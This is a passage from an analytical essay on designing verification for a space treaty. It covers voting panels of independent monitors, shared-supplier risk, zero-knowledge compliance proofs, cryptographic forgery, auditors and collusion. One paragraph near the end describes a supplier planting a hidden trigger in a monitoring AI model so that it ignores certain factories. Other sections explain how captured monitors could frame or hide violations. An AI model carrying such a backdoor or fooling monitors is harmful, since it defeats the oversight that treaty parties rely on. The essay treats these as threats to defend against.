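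The accident probably involved a nuclear-powered missile, which would not have broken the test ban. Russia's silence drew attention to something it apparently wanted to hide, but also limited what others could learn. A space monitor that relied on each country's own sensors would have the same problem, so it would also need outside sensors that could observe the same activity.

### Three votes out of five

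If every state judges for itself, no one controls the verdict, but the result can be nearly 200 separate verdicts. If a treaty needs one common finding, several independent monitors can vote on it.

Suppose that five monitors examine every site, each with its own sensors, models and staff. Each detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of lawful sites, and the panel raises an alarm when any three agree. If their errors are independent, the chance of detecting a violation is the chance that five, four or three of them notice it:

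0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.991

The same sum with 0.01 in place of 0.9, and 0.99 in place of 0.1, gives the chance of a false alarm, which is about 1 in 100,000. The panel therefore misses about a tenth as many violations as a single monitor and raises about a thousandth as many false alarms. (With two real violations among 100,000 sites, about two in three of its alarms would be real.)

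Now suppose that an attacker controls two of the five monitors and makes them vote however it likes.

| Votes needed | Violations detected, no monitor captured | False alarms, no monitor captured | Two captured: chance of framing a chosen lawful site | Two captured: chance of hiding a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 1 in 20 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 3% |
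| 3 | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 27% |
| 4 | 92% | 1 in 20 million | 0.03% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 100% |

Three votes is the only threshold at which two captured monitors can neither frame a lawful site on their own nor be sure of hiding a violation. They can frame a site only if at least one of the three honest monitors wrongly flags it, and they can hide a violation only if at least one of those three misses it, which happens about a quarter of the time.

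An attacker that would settle for accusing a rival of any violation could do better than the table suggests. It could wait for an honest monitor to report a violation by mistake, then back that report. Among 100 lawful sites belonging to the rival, it would find about three such chances. Most of these would disappear if the honest monitor had to repeat its measurement before the panel published, provided the second measurement didn't repeat the first error.

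Even if honest members make no mistakes, a panel needs at least 2b + 1 members to prevent b captured members from forcing a result either way. It therefore takes five monitors to protect against two captured ones, and seven to protect against three. Each monitor needs money, staff and access to sensitive sites, and is another place from which secrets can leak.

Voting also makes detection worse when the monitors are poor. If each detected only 40 per cent of small hidden factories, a majority of five would detect about 32 per cent. For faint signals, it would be better to combine the measurements before judging them, as astronomers do when they add up several faint images. But the monitors would then rely on the same data and share any errors in it.

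### When five monitors share a supplier

The voting figures depend heavily on the monitors making their errors independently. If a tenth of each monitor's false alarms came from a flaw all five shared, the panel would wrongly flag about 1 lawful site in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If half the violations each monitor missed were invisible to all five, the detection rate would fall from 99 to about 95 per cent.

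Shared suppliers also make capture easier. Five governments might each run a monitor, but three of them might license the same AI model. Whoever tampered with that model would control three votes without bribing or threatening any government. The same is true if three monitors buy images from one satellite company, store their data with one cloud provider or use chips with the same hidden defect. Anyone checking the panel's independence should therefore count the separate suppliers of each thing it needs, because five models that share two sources of images offer much less protection than five models that each have their own.

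Real diversity would require some monitors to use a worse model or a less sharp camera because another already used the best one. In this example, that loss is often worth accepting. If one monitor detected only 80 per cent of violations but its errors were independent of the others', the panel would still detect almost 99 per cent.

### A guardian that works alone

In Forethought's nightwatchman proposal, adding designs has the opposite effect, because each colony has only one guardian and a single flawed guardian might be enough to cause a disaster.

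Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If five designs each guard a different colony, the chance that at least one colony has a flawed guardian is 4.9 per cent. If all five vote on every decision in one place, the system fails only when at least three are flawed, a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Going from five designs to seven raises the chance of a flawed guardian in at least one colony to 6.8 per cent and cuts the chance that the voting system fails to about 1 in 3 million.

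A panel on every probe would be hard to keep divided. It is useful only if no member can overpower, deceive or bribe the others, but a guardian is supposed to be able to defeat any opposition in its colony. The colony would need something like a launch lock that physically required three keys, and the panel members would have to be unable to build a way around it. Near Earth, states already have separate territories, armies and computers, so a panel has a much better chance of staying divided.

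### Proving compliance without revealing everything

Governments and companies will resist monitors that learn all their secrets. Structured transparency is meant to limit what monitors learn. The parties agree beforehand who may learn which facts and for what purpose, then build the system so that nobody can learn more. Forethought suggests it as a way to keep a guardian within a narrow remit.

Suppose a rocket company has to show that it sent less than 1,000 tonnes beyond Earth orbit this year, but doesn't want to reveal its customers or what each container weighed. Cryptography could help as follows:

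1. A sealed scale at the launch site weighs each container and signs the reading with a secret digital key. The signature shows which scale produced the reading and that nobody has changed it.
2. The company publishes a sealed digital fingerprint of each reading, which hides the weight but prevents the company from substituting another one later.
3. The company publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Here the statement is that every hidden reading has a valid signature and that the total is below 1,000 tonnes.
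4. Each government checks the proof on its own computer. Inspectors also weigh a few randomly chosen containers and have the company reveal the readings for those.

The mathematics can't prove that every container was weighed. Somebody has to watch the loading doors, confirm that the scale is accurate and make sure that no cargo joins the ship in orbit. The company must also be unable to extract the scale's key. Scher and Thiergart describe the same weakness in AI chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

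Inspectors can take some of the equipment apart to check whether the rest is likely to be sound. If a company supplied 100 sealed scales, five of them doctored, inspectors who dismantled 20 at random would have about a 68 per cent chance of opening at least one doctored scale, though they might not recognise a well-hidden change to a chip. They would also destroy a fifth of the scales.

A total mass is easy to define mathematically, but it is harder to define whether a set of machines could reproduce itself. To check this, a company might let an AI model read its designs inside a sealed computer and report only "consistent with the declaration", "inconsistent" or "unclear". Each answer would reveal at most about 1.6 bits of information, although a model that could ask for inspections or write explanations would reveal much more. Scher and Thiergart discuss secure areas of a chip that run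 only code both sides have approved. In 2024 they expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing AI chips could resist a well-resourced state. They also describe adding a guard processor to existing chips, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, and thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

Both sides would still have to trust the sealed computer. The company would worry that it contained a hidden way to copy the company's designs, and the other governments would worry that it contained a hidden instruction to approve them. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that all rivals trust "a tall order".

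### What broken cryptography would do to the evidence

Digital signatures are secure only as long as nobody finds a fast way to solve the mathematical problems behind them. Suppose an AI company or an intelligence agency found a weakness in the method the monitor's sensors use to sign their readings.

An attacker could use this weakness to forge a reading from a scale or thermal camera without touching the device. The attacker could also forge old readings, because a signature that nobody could fake in 2026 would prove little in 2030 if someone had since learned to fake it. A state could then replace ten years of honest measurements with a convincing false history. Zero-knowledge proofs may rely on the same mathematics, in which case a violator could produce a valid-looking proof of compliance. Anyone who had stored a company's encrypted designs might also be able to read them.

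Several defences against forgery don't depend on a single algorithm. Rival governments can each keep a copy of every reading from the day it arrives, so a forger would have to alter all the copies. Sensors can sign each reading twice, with methods based on different mathematics, and the monitor can sign its old archives again with a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. These measures require storage, computing power and some coordination, which would cost little compared with the sensors.

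Equipment on Mars is harder to fix. Engineers could send new software, but the equipment has to check that the update is genuine, and it may have to use the broken method to do so. It should therefore carry a second, unrelated method for checking updates from the start. Whoever found the weakness might also keep it secret, so one government could know for years that the evidence was easy to forge while the others still trusted it. A rival would have good reason to refuse a monitor whose evidence depended on cryptography alone.

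### Separate jobs, expiry dates and auditors

A space treaty could copy the test-ban network's division of labour. States would own the sensors, a joint centre would process the data, the panel would vote on violations, and governments would decide how to respond. A different body would have to approve changes to the rule. Nobody could then accuse a rival, convict it and attack it without help from others.

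But each handover takes time. A test-ban inspection alone can last up to 130 days, which would be a serious delay if the industry doubled in size every month. One government could also still control the monitoring if it chose the people in every body. To help prevent this, the test-ban treaty forbids its organisation's staff to take instructions from governments and limits the organisation's head to two four-year terms.

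Expiry dates make it harder for a monitor to outlive its purpose. The treaty might give the monitor its powers for ten years at a time and require a two-thirds vote to renew them. But violators could wait for the deadline, and a large member could demand favours in return for its vote. Russia ended the UN panel on North Korean sanctions by vetoing its renewal. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, lasts indefinitely, but a single negative vote can block an amendment, so members would find it very hard to correct a bad rule.

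A reasonable compromise would be to let the least dangerous powers continue by default and make the others expire. Telescopes could keep watching asteroids without a vote, while access to company records would lapse unless members renewed it. The data centre could use keys that expire on the same date, so that officials couldn't secretly keep reading the records.

Outside auditors could test the monitors by planting harmless mock violations, such as suspicious purchase orders. If a monitor that normally detects 90 per cent of violations missed ten in a row from one country, the chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 10 billion. Auditors could also look for shared errors. Two independent monitors in the example would both wrongly flag the same site in about ten of 100,000 cases. If they did so in 200, they would probably have a common flaw or be working together.

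Auditors need broad access, which makes them another group that could leak secrets. They would also have trouble catching a monitor that reported accurately for years and then gave one false report about the most important case.

### Withdrawal, tampering and collusion

If a great power withdraws and takes its monitor with it, and the panel still requires three votes, the four remaining monitors detect about 95 per cent of violations. If a second power follows, all three remaining monitors must agree, and detection falls to 73 per cent. Lowering the threshold to two would restore it to 97 per cent but raise false alarms to about 1 in 3,400. The treaty should specify such changes in advance, because members would otherwise have to negotiate them during a crisis.

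If a country left a space agreement, losing its sensors would be worse than losing its vote. A government can leave the test-ban treaty with only six months' notice, and it would take its monitoring stations with it. If the same happened under a space agreement, rivals could still see the country's launches from outside, but they would lose the scales, cameras and records at its launch sites. If the United States left, the other members might also have few rockets to launch replacement satellites. They would need spares already in orbit, so they would have to pay for satellites that mostly duplicated American ones.

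A power can also remain a member but stop paying. Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) says that Washington was reportedly limiting funds for two leading non-proliferation agencies in October 2026, although the State Department had said that they directly advance American security. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems also threaten the monitoring of nuclear tests. Capping each member's share of the budget would limit the damage, but smaller and poorer members would have to pay more.

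A supplier could tamper with its AI model so that the model ignores any factory with a certain pattern on the roof. Ordinary tests would probably never include that pattern. If only one monitor used the model, the other four would still detect about 95 per cent of violations, but if three used it, the supplier could hide any factory. The best protection is to give all members the raw images, as the test-ban network does with its data, so that they can run different models on them, including better ones built years later. Sharing the images would expose more commercial secrets. A treaty would also have to specify suppliers' obligations to the monitor, since Bratu and Azcárate Ortega found in 2025 that no binding international rules specifically covered the use of AI in space.

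Collusion is the hardest attack to withstand. If three of the five monitors belong to allies, they can convict or acquit anyone. Giving two seats to each of two rival blocs and one to a neutral country would prevent this, but everyone would then have a reason to bribe or threaten the neutral monitor. Requiring a vote from each bloc would protect both from false accusations, but it would let each bloc veto findings against its own members, as the permanent members of the Security Council can. Any voting rule that completely protects a bloc from false accusations also gives it a way to block true ones.

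The United States and China might also agree to overlook each other's violations. They would then have little to fear from the vote, because few others could stop them whatever the result. Smaller countries with access to the raw data could at least publish what the two were doing, and withhold parts and ground stations. In 1978 France couldn't even have published such evidence, because it had no images.
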